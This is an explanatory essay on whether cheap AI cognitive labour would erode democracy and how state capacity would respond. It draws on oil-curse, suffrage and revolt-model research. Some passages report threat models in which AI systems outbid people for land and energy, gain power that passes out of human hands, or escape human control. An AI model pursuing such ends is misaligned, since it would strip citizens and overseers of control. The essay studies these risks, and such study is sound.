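# Would cheap AI cognitive labour undermine democratic institutions, and how would state capacity respond?

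## What cheap cognitive labour, democracy and state capacity mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the work that once needed a paid, educated person, such as drafting contracts and checking tax returns. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether very cheap cognitive labour weakens or strengthens citizens' control over their governments, and whether states will gain or lose the ability to govern.

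Cognitive labour is work done by reading, writing, reasoning, planning and deciding. Machine labour is cognitive labour that AI systems do in people's place. Democratic institutions are free elections and the bodies and rights that make elections count: legislatures, courts, a rule-bound civil service, a free press and the right to organise. Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when office-holders weaken these institutions. Leverage is whatever citizens can withhold from their rulers to win concessions, such as work, taxes, military service or obedience.

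### Three meanings of "cheap"

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. But buyers want finished work, which a person often has to check before anyone can rely on it. "Cheap" can therefore refer to the price per token, the price per completed task, or the price per completed task including human checking.

The price per token is the easiest to observe. In September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed its V4 Pro model at $1.32 per million tokens read (about the length of several novels) and $3.96 per million written, the peak rates that *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) uses for its cost estimates. The price of performance equal to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to a Stanford figure cited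 in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

The later decline looks slower. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a token of constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Sellers cut the prices of models already on the market by only about 7% a year, and the rest of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Almost all of the overall fall came in 2025, and the constant-quality price did not fall from January to July 2026. Other ways of handling measurement error and suspect benchmarks give central estimates between roughly 29% and 59% a year.

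A cheap token does not guarantee a cheap task. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, defines the cost of a correct answer as

C = p × T / A

where p is the price per token, T the number of tokens the model uses to reach an answer, and A its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. Take a model that charges $4 per million tokens, uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Each correct answer costs 25 cents. If the token price halves but the model now uses three times as many tokens, the cost rises to 37.5 cents. Token use has in fact grown enormously. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the growth in tokens generated per task at about 100,000-fold over seven years, a period in which the tasks themselves became much longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the related point in a reply to Ord that harder tasks often need more steps by their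 nature.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI provide the best evidence that tasks of a given difficulty have nonetheless become cheaper. They estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article by the Portuguese technology site Pplware, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting both the tokens it used and the price per token. An OpenAI model from January 2025 met a set standard on doctoral-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna met the same standard for $0.0004 a question.

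That is a much steeper fall than Zhu found for tokens, but the two estimates measure different things. Emberson and Roodman follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. They acknowledge that real customers rarely do this, that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that a good test score is not the same as useful work. Zhu looked at the wider market and could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. Two of the paper's three series rise and one falls, and the margin of error around each includes no change, so Zhu withdrew an earlier result on this. This doesn't refute the thirteenfold figure, because Zhu's series cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier and rest on token counts from a single summer. A question of fixed difficulty almost certainly costs far less to answer than it did in 2023. It is still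 unclear whether the same holds for the average job that a firm or a ministry buys.

Customers can end up paying more in either case, because they give the models longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current leading models complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown as the tasks have become longer. The estimate applies to tasks long enough that a model succeeds half the time, so someone has to check whether each attempt succeeded.

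The price including human checking is therefore the hardest to estimate, but a hypothetical example shows what it depends on. Suppose a job takes a professional ten hours at $100 an hour, or $1,000. A machine attempt at 3% of that costs $30, and two hours of checking add $200. If half the attempts fail and the professional must then redo the job from scratch, that adds $500 on average, for a total of $730. Making the machine ten times cheaper only lowers the total to $703. At that stage cheaper tokens hardly matter, and the saving depends on how reliable the machine is and how quickly a person can spot its mistakes.

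Someone who doesn't care whether the output is right pays only the $30. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats this gap as a political problem in its own right, because plausible text has become far cheaper to produce than to verify and public institutions usually do the verifying.

### What the systems can do, and who uses them

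METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, estimates that this horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on an ordinary computer, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

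Models look less capable when tested on actual office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but they are closer to the jobs at issue here than exam questions are.

What AI companies spend and build is an indirect guide to adoption. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money goes to developing new models, so the figure overstates how much customers use. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's count. The group also calculates that the computing capacity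 companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, though it leaves open whether there is enough work for them.

Organisations may not use all the agents they have the capacity to run, and they have often been slow to adopt AI. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite evidence that workers saw large potential gains from ChatGPT but that employers' restrictions and a lack of training held them back. Old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff also delay adoption. The US government's inventory of its own AI uses, which began in 2023, listed more than 1,000. Most processed data or supported officials' decisions, and Bullock and colleagues found no agents in the inventory that completed varied and complex work by themselves.

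### State capacity and the narrow corridor

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. It has a fiscal part (raising revenue), an administrative part (applying rules to particular people and cases) and a coercive part (enforcing those rules against people who resist). Machine labour most directly affects the administrative part, since most of that work is reading files and making decisions. It can also help a government see what it governs, which Bullock and colleagues call legibility, a term they borrow from the political scientist James C. Scott. India's move from cash to electronic payments, for example, made far more of the economy visible to officials, which helped suppress black markets.

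The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power, a ruler's freedom to act without negotiating with society, from infrastructural power, the ability to carry out policies throughout society. A state can have much of one and little of the other, so a capable state need not be overbearing. A dictator who jails critics at will may fail to collect taxes outside the capital, while a government that delivers a pension to every household may still lose in court. Machine labour could increase either kind of power, and evidence that an agency has become more efficient does not show which kind has grown.

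The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson built a theory of liberty around this balance. They argue that people are free only where state and society are both strong and neither dominates, a condition they call the narrow corridor. They use Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, to describe what lies on either side. The despotic Leviathan overpowers society, while the absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to extend their power, and because new technology can tip the balance between them.

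Bullock and colleagues apply this theory to artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Today's systems fall short of that on Epoch AI's office tests, so the argument is mainly about pressures that would grow as the systems improve.

The push towards despotism starts when monitoring becomes cheaper. Once software can watch every camera feed and read every filing, officials can enforce existing rules more strictly and monitor areas they used to ignore. Bullock and colleagues call the end point "perfect enforcement", where the state punishes every minor breach. This would be harsh even if the laws were fair, because legislators write many rules expecting officers to use discretion. For example, drivers regularly roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and police mostly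 let them. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the US road-safety regulator could see every instance, and a recall followed in 2022.

The same tools push towards an absent state when people and companies use them. They can use AI to build financial structures too intricate for officials to follow, or to create synthetic identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could generate more activity than any government agency can track. New organisations that coordinate people and machines well might also outperform public bodies, which could make the state seem less legitimate to citizens. Electronic payments are a small precedent here too, since Bitcoin opened new routes for money laundering while ordinary transactions were becoming easier to see.

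The corridor helps describe the directions in which a country can move, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how close a particular country is to either edge. A government could also move toward both edges at once, by becoming much better at watching people while falling behind in answering their complaints.

### Four outcomes that need separate evidence

Much writing on AI and democracy conflates erosion of leverage, capture by a few, overload of institutions and catastrophic outcomes. A country could suffer any of the first three without the others, and the remedies differ.

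Citizens lose leverage when rulers need less from them, because they have less to withhold. This can happen without anyone intending it. It is central to what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without a sudden takeover.

Capture means that a small group, such as a ruling clique or the owners of a few AI companies, gains control of systems that everyone else depends on. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a less obvious form, in which a government that buys an advanced model also gets the values its developer built into it, and authority over those values passes from elected officials to the company. The rising cost of training the most advanced language models adds to the worry. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in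 Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, even as older capabilities have become cheap for everyone.

Lost leverage and "power concentration" can each occur without the other, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put the first under the heading of the second. Citizens could lose leverage in a country where hundreds of AI firms compete and none dominates, and a small group could seize a state that still needs everybody's work.

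Overload means that institutions receive more than they can properly read and decide. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an agency that asks for public comments on a proposed rule, checks every sender's identity and receives no fraudulent submissions. But officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author cared and knew something, and they may misread what the public wants once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds. Courts face a related problem when people without lawyers (pro se litigants) can file claims at almost no cost. Overload may not make anyone more powerful, and resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb harm and recover, can address it without stopping the technology from spreading.

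An outcome is catastrophic if citizens lose the ability to remove or constrain their rulers and cannot regain it by ordinary political means. Erosion, capture and overload might lead to such an outcome or stop well short of it. Backsliding does not count as catastrophic while citizens can still vote out the government responsible. An outcome can be catastrophic without a machine escaping human control or an AI-assisted biological attack, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classify separately as existential risks.

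### A tax office that automates its audits

The US Internal Revenue Service already uses software, the Automated Correspondence Exam system, to open and process audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. Bullock and colleagues explain that the system concentrates on these claimants because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules, which is partly why they face a high audit rate that falls heavily on Black single mothers. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances before opening an audit over a small discrepancy. It could also read the complicated returns of the rich, which would raise the state's capacity and make enforcement more even.

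Better detection does not raise revenue by itself, though. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's findings. The state's administrative capacity had improved in detection, but its fiscal and coercive capacity had not kept up.

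If a tax office hands the whole job to machines, from selecting returns for checks to ruling on objections, taxpayers and the office's own clerks lose some leverage. A mass refusal to file is easier to break when software can assess everyone who doesn't file. Capture is a separate risk that depends on who can change the rule that selects returns and who else can see the change. If a minister or a supplier can change it in secret, an accurate system is as dangerous as a faulty one. Overload happens when taxpayers answer every letter with a machine-written objection that costs them a few cents, while the office has to pay people to check its replies.

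A country could still be a democracy if an office had all of these problems, as long as a court can cancel a wrongful audit and voters can replace the government that ordered it. The outcome becomes catastrophic if the government uses audits to ruin the parties, newspapers and judges that could stop it and no later election or lawsuit can undo the damage.

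## Whether democracy depends on rulers needing people's work

People who expect AI to weaken democracy often start from a claim about history, that rulers shared power because they could not manage without the population. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Elites conceded the vote because they needed ordinary people as workers and soldiers and feared that they would revolt.
2. Machine labour removes that need, and machines may also make revolts easier to suppress.
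3. Nothing else holds the concession in place.
4. So democracy recedes.

If elites extended the vote for reasons other than their need for people's work, or if something other than that need now protects it, machines could do most of the world's work without anyone losing the right to vote.

### Four versions of the argument

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made the argument from long-run history in 2021. Kings, priests and dictators ran almost every state for about 5,000 years, and democracy became common only in the last 200. He suggested that industrialisation had created unusually good conditions for it. Landowners in farming societies had a lot to fear from voters, because a government can easily divide up land and its owner cannot move it. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can build the next one abroad. Industrial elites also had more to fear from refusing the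 vote, since workers had crowded into cities and many had served in mass armies. Automation would reverse much of this. Strikes and draft refusal would lose their force, and redistribution would become simpler once most income came from investments and welfare payments.

Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. He based this more on the long history of dictatorship than on economic theory, which he thought made the outlook less clear. That history is also open to interpretation, because some social changes last much longer than others. Witch-hunting in early modern Europe rose and vanished within about two centuries, but Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer.

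*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts less weight on what elites want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so a government that neglects its people's basic needs eventually stops functioning. They call this dependence a source of "implicit" alignment with what people want, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

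Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives people's loss of influence. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which speeds up their replacement. The population might stay well off through shares or a basic income while its influence over what the economy produces shrinks towards nothing. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy. People also lose political influence, because companies can spend their gains on shaping policy. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial without quantifying it, and they believe the result could be irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

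*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a much faster break. Carvalho argues that the owners of capital, skilled people and labourers have depended on each other throughout history, and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end that dependence. Elites would then have a reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to pay for a basic income. In January 2025, he expected AI to match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks in under five years. But he presents political collapse as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to plan for, and he accepts that progress may slow and that AI's effects may resemble those of earlier automation.

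In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies emerged and why they survived, and concludes that AI threatens both sets of causes. He considers large-scale automation particularly likely within five to ten years and thinks dictatorships could then replace democracies, gradually or suddenly. He describes an economic route, through inequality and the falling value of educated workers, and a military one, through weapons that don't require large numbers of soldiers.

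Garfinkel's odds cover a thousand years, so they are of little use for predicting the next five. Someone could accept them and still think Carvalho's scenario far-fetched. These writers also disagree about who would end up in charge. Carvalho and von Knebel mostly worry about a human elite that no longer needs everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems and the elite could eventually lose out too.

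### When revolt pays

Economists have worked out the part of the argument about revolt most precisely. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) divide society into a small elite and a larger group of citizens. The two groups want different policies, especially on taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish de facto power, which a group has through force, from de jure power, which it has through political institutions such as elections. Citizens of a dictatorship may have no vote and still sometimes be able to overwhelm the government.

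Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition under which they would want to. Let θ (theta) be the elite's share of national income and µ (mu) the share of income that a revolt would permanently destroy. If the elite redistributes nothing, citizens receive 1 − θ between them. After a revolt they take everything that is left, 1 − µ. Revolt pays if

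1 − µ > 1 − θ, or more simply θ > µ

Suppose national income is 100, θ is 0.5 and µ is 0.4. Citizens have 50 now and would have 60 after a revolt, so their threat is credible and the elite has to offer them something. Suppose automation then raises θ to 0.8. If µ rises to 0.7, citizens have 20 and would have 30 after a revolt. They would still gain 10, but that is now half of their income instead of a fifth, so the threat has grown in relative terms. If µ rises to 0.9, a revolt would leave them with only 10, so the threat is no longer credible.

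Automation could raise or lower µ, so the model alone can't be used to predict which of these would happen. If owners could lock or wipe their systems from abroad during an uprising, rebels would capture useless hardware, and µ would be close to 1. If automated factories and data centres kept running whoever held them, without relying on engineers who might flee, µ could be lower than it is today.

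Citizens in this model have fixed incomes and cannot strike, so they can put pressure on elites only by threatening revolt. The model therefore supports the claim that elites feared revolt, but not that they needed workers. It also makes revolt look easier than it is. In *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, Apolte (2010) objects that Acemoglu and Robinson set aside the difficulty of acting together and infer what a group will do from what would benefit it. Everyone gains from a successful revolt whether or not they took part, so each person would rather leave the danger to others. θ could therefore stay far above µ for decades without an uprising. The model partly allows for this by letting µ vary, so that revolt is possible only when citizens manage to organise.

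This variation also explains why a frightened elite might offer votes instead of money. Acemoglu and Robinson point out in *Theory of Political Transitions* that the threat of revolution usually passes, so redistribution today doesn't guarantee redistribution later. The vote gives citizens power that remains after the threat has passed. In their model, elites prefer to redistribute when citizens believe the payments will continue, because they lose less that way than by giving up power, and they extend the vote when citizens don't believe it. The rarer the chances to revolt, the less citizens trust promises of future payments. Automation that made revolt rarer but still possible could therefore push some dictatorships towards elections, contrary to the leverage argument, although the elite would concede nothing if automation ruled out revolt completely.

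Elites can also choose repression, and inequality makes that choice more attractive. Suppose the elite is a tenth of the population and taxation wastes a share of national income equal to half the square of the tax rate. A poor majority would then vote for a tax rate of about 44% when θ, the elite's share of income, is 0.5, and about 78% when θ is 0.8. Even after receiving its share of the benefits, the elite would lose about 38% of its income at the lower θ and 72% at the higher one. It would spend far more on police and soldiers to avoid the larger loss. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. Where inequality is low, citizens gain too little from revolt to threaten one, and where it is very high, the elite would rather repress them. Automation that raised θ to 0.8 could give citizens a stronger motive to revolt and still make democracy less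 likely, particularly if it also made repression cheaper.

### How people won the vote

There is reasonable evidence that fear of revolt contributed to democratic reform. According to Acemoglu, most countries that became more democratic in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America did so amid social unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, reportedly said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen compared the share of adults who could vote in European countries with measures of revolutionary threat. Because some third factor could have caused both unrest and reform, they used events in neighbouring countries, weighted by distance, as a source of pressure from outside. This does not fully solve the problem, because people can also copy a neighbour's reforms without anyone feeling threatened. Acemoglu describes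 the evidence as consistent with the theory but says much remains to be done.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a weak test, since a general strike or a crowd outside parliament can frighten a government without guns.

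He puts more weight on armies. Governments that fought with mass armies needed willing recruits, who were easier to raise when the government also extended political rights. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars, and citizens who paid higher taxes for those wars also demanded votes in return. The timing is consistent with a bargain, but wars also discredit governments and break up old elites, which could have led to reform without a bargain. A mass army also doesn't guarantee free elections, since the Soviet Union conscripted millions and held no competitive ones.

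Rulers have often needed workers badly and still refused them political rights. South Africa's economy under apartheid relied on Black workers who had no vote. The first English factories also employed large numbers of unskilled workers when, at most, well-off men could vote (Boix 2021, *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*). In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, a summary of his book of that name, Boix argues that universal suffrage became possible when the assembly line created demand for more skilled workers. Their wages rose, and incomes became more equal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person receives everything), fell from 0.5 or more in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 in the North Atlantic economies by the mid-twentieth. The rich then had less to fear from how a majority would vote.

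The dates don't fit every country. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 and Germany did so for its national parliament in 1871, decades before the assembly line, although the German parliament could not choose the government. But if Boix is broadly right, work helped democracy mainly by spreading income, so a country that spread income another way, such as by giving everyone a share in the machines, might keep much of the political benefit.

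Other explanations for a wider franchise don't rely on citizens' leverage. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico suggest that it could serve the elite by reducing clientelism, in which politicians buy support with favours to particular people or groups. That motive would survive automation. Oded Galor and Omer Moav suggest that elites widened the vote as part of a profitable investment in people's skills, a motive that machine labour would remove. Von Knebel sees a problem with this kind of explanation, because the gains from an educated workforce took decades to arrive and were spread too widely for a single factory owner to expect much from them.

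Acemoglu and Robinson say that their theory probably explains male suffrage better than women's suffrage, which they link to changing gender roles as women entered the workforce. On this account, women's work helped them gain the vote without any threat of revolt. Rulers' need for their people and fear of revolt almost certainly helped to widen the vote in some countries, but the evidence does not show that these were the only causes or that the same causes operated everywhere.

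### How much of the need machines could remove

Machine labour would have to replace far more work than it does now before rulers and employers could do without most people. Kulveit and colleagues state that the share of US national income paid for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Boix cites estimates that it fell from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% from the mid-1980s onwards. In industries that spend heavily on research, it fell much more steeply, from 80% in the mid-1970s to 60% in 2011. These estimates predate current AI systems and so don't measure their effect, but workers still received most of the income after decades of computerisation.

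Boix distinguishes full automation, in which no one works in production, from "quasi-automation", in which machines replace everyone except very skilled workers. In 2021, he thought quasi-automation was more likely. Quasi-automation would leave some people with a great deal of leverage. A government that could replace its clerks might still depend on the engineers who maintain its systems, and those few engineers would have no obvious reason to strike on the clerks' behalf. Soldiers and people in other physical jobs may also keep their leverage longer, because AI most directly replaces cognitive work. Von Knebel himself doubts that drones will entirely replace military personnel in the near term.

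Partial automation could still change politics. Boix explains that employers supported public schools and clinics in the twentieth century because they wanted a healthy, well-trained workforce. AI companies that hire only a fraction of the population would get little from that spending and might oppose it. Voters without good jobs might ask for redistribution instead of training, which would sharpen the conflict.

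The decline of trade unions is an imperfect test of what happens when workers lose leverage. About a third of American workers belonged to a union just after the Second World War, compared with around 10% when Boix wrote. Americans kept their elections, but influence moved towards people with money. The richest 0.01% of households gave 10% to 15% of campaign contributions until the early 1990s. In 2012 they gave 40%, four times as much as organised labour. If machine labour weakens workers further, elections may likewise continue at first while most voters get less from them.

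### Why elites might leave the vote in place

A country may need different conditions to become a democracy than to remain one. Acemoglu's basic model cannot show whether they differ, because it assumes that the elite cannot take back the vote. The claim that democracy will recede once citizens lose their leverage therefore needs other support.

A right to vote is not enough on its own. Argentina's 1853 constitution gave all men the vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson date real democracy there to the reforms of 1912 because electoral corruption was widespread until then. They also note that rich people in established democracies influence policy through lobbying and bribery.

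Another model in Acemoglu's slides shows how far such influence could go. Each member of a landowning elite decides how much to spend on de facto power to keep wages low. When democracy gives citizens more power, the landowners spend just enough more to cancel the gain, and economic policy favours them as often as before. But if democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, there can also be a stable outcome in which no landowner spends anything to overturn it, because none expects the others to join in. Democracy then lasts indefinitely because of the landowners' expectations about each other, whether or not anyone needs people's work.

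In the model, a smaller elite spends more and wins more often, which is a reason against letting a small group control the most capable AI systems. But the model's landowners are motivated by holding down wages, and an elite that employs nobody would not have that motive, though it would still want to avoid taxes.

Democracies may also last because they work better than the alternatives. Von Knebel cites an estimate that income per person rises by about 20% after a country democratises, along with evidence that democracies tend to win their wars and handle information better than central planners did. He expects AI to erode these advantages, for example by letting a central authority process more data than Soviet planners could. This is plausible but untested, and he acknowledges that researchers still dispute some of the advantages. Even if dictatorships became better at growing their economies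 or fighting wars, democracies would not necessarily collapse.

Boix offers a more direct reason for democracies to survive, which he calls "re-equilibration". When a new technology harms many voters, politicians who want to win elections have to respond, perhaps by paying for education or restricting the technology. If their measures work, the losers have less reason to turn against democracy. He says this works only if the shock is not too sudden or too large and politicians still answer to the public instead of to a few donors or companies.

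Speed therefore matters a great deal. Garfinkel's timescale would give voters dozens of elections to correct their governments' mistakes, while Carvalho's might give them one or two. The people who owned the machines could use their new wealth to influence even those.

### Whether high incomes protect democracy

Rich countries are more likely to be democracies. In the 1990s Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued that this is mostly because wealth helps democracies survive, and that growth does little to turn dictatorships into democracies. In their data, which covered 1950 to 1990, no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

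Boix reports a similar pattern over a longer period, counting 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person (in 1996 dollars), and another third in countries with incomes between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened above $10,000. He argues that a tax of a given size matters less to people the richer they are, so wealthy people in a rich country have less reason to risk a dictatorship to avoid it. In research with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller on all sovereign countries since 1900, he also found that high development cancels the harm that inequality does to democratic stability. On this view, if AI makes rich countries richer, it could strengthen their democracies even as it makes them less equal.

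Later work gives reasons for caution. Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors found in 2008 that the link between income and democracy disappears when researchers compare each country with its own past, which suggests that older historical differences may explain both. Von Knebel cites research showing that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to start but gives no protection once it has started, when only about a fifth of democracies avoid a breakdown. The data behind the $10,000 threshold also end in 2007. In 2020 V-Dem, a research project that rates political regimes, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although its income was well above that level. Hungary's opposition could still contest elections, so the outcome was not catastrophic, but it shows that a high income does not rule out serious backsliding.

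A larger problem is that the rich democracies in these data were countries where most people lived from work. Suppose average income is $60,000 and a tenth of the population receives 80% of the total. The other nine-tenths then average about $13,300 each, and in an automated economy much of that could come from government payments. Such a country would count as rich in Boix's data, but there is no record of democracies like it surviving or failing. The historical evidence is therefore reassuring about early automation, but much less so about full automation.

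Even if the rich don't mind taxes much, their attitude to democracy also depends on whether they can move their wealth out of a government's reach. Boix expects AI to make them more willing to accept democracy, because owners of digital know-how can move it between countries and so have less to fear from voters. Von Knebel worries that data and computing power could be more like oil, which owners can't move and so have more reason to protect by force. Both could be partly right, since a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours but can't move a data centre or its power supply. However, if owners tolerate elections only because voters can't tax them, elections will survive but won't do much to spread the gains from AI.

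### People who vote without working

Pensioners already hold political power without working. They cannot strike, and no government expects to draft them, yet politicians in rich democracies are wary of cutting their pensions. Pensioners have this power because they vote in large numbers and parties compete for their support, so political power does not have to depend on a person's own labour.

Defenders of the leverage argument can reasonably reply that pensioners live among people who still work, many of whom are their children and most of whom expect to retire. A government that took the vote from the old would also face opposition from younger workers. So the example of pensioners shows that a large minority can keep its power without economic leverage, but not that a whole population could.

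The Gulf monarchies may be the closest existing cases of rulers who don't need their people's work. Oil pays for services, and citizens have little say in government. Von Knebel suggests that an elite that no longer needed workers might govern in the same way, by providing enough to keep people content. But most of these states were not established democracies when the oil money arrived, so they are better evidence that such rulers can avoid granting the vote than that they could take it away.

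Taking the vote away would also be harder than refusing to grant it. Acemoglu and Robinson explain political change mainly by what people expect to gain or lose, but they accept that some people value democracy for its own sake. A population that has voted for generations would probably resist losing the right. An elite would have to agree on the attempt, win over or bypass the courts, and find officials and soldiers, or machines, to carry it out.

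## Whether a state funded by machine income still answers to citizens

Rulers have needed people's money as well as their work and military service. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed, because it collects more when they earn more. It also has a reason not to provoke them, since they can emigrate or hide their earnings. If machines produced most of the income, the government could tax the machines' owners instead, and it would lose much less revenue by neglecting everyone else.

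In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) develop this argument by comparing AI with oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from sources that do not depend on its citizens' work, such as oil. Many countries rich in natural resources have grown more slowly and stayed poorer than others, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. AI that replaced most workers would remove the first reason, so a government would get no financial return from building schools. Drago and Laine expect the curse from AI to be stronger than the one from oil, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies.

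Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if other governments came to rely on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

However, governments with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that the threat of revolt pushed Oman's rulers to spend on welfare.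 Drago and Laine quote them and reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat. But generous public spending is a poor test of whether a state answers to its citizens, because Omanis got good hospitals without gaining control of their government.

### What oil did to democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for the state's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. A rise of one standard deviation in oil dependence, roughly the typical gap between a country and the average, lowered the score by 0.49 points. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose 1.5 points.

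Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. This fits the fiscal argument, because farming employs many more people and pays less of its income directly to the state. Ross considered three ways oil might hinder democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, oil can make a country rich without the education and specialised jobs that tend to produce pressure for democracy. Scholars dispute the role of taxes. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, argued that harsh taxation there had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

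The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross's model predicts that a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income had been $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. He saw no discernible effect of large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

These results rely heavily on comparisons between countries, which may differ in ways that Ross did not measure. In a footnote, he reports that oil had no statistically significant effect when he compared each country with its own past. Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred their criticism on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. They followed countries over time, using records going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to support dictatorship. They also traced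 the histories of 53 states that relied on resources, and concluded that 45 were politically unharmed or even better off and that only eight might have been harmed.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the years before the 1970s. But they found that from about 1980, oil strongly reduced a dictatorship's chances of becoming a democracy. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries with oil income of at least $500 per person count as producers. Andersen and Ross also objected that the 53 histories lacked a comparison group. Most of those countries became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil democratised much more.

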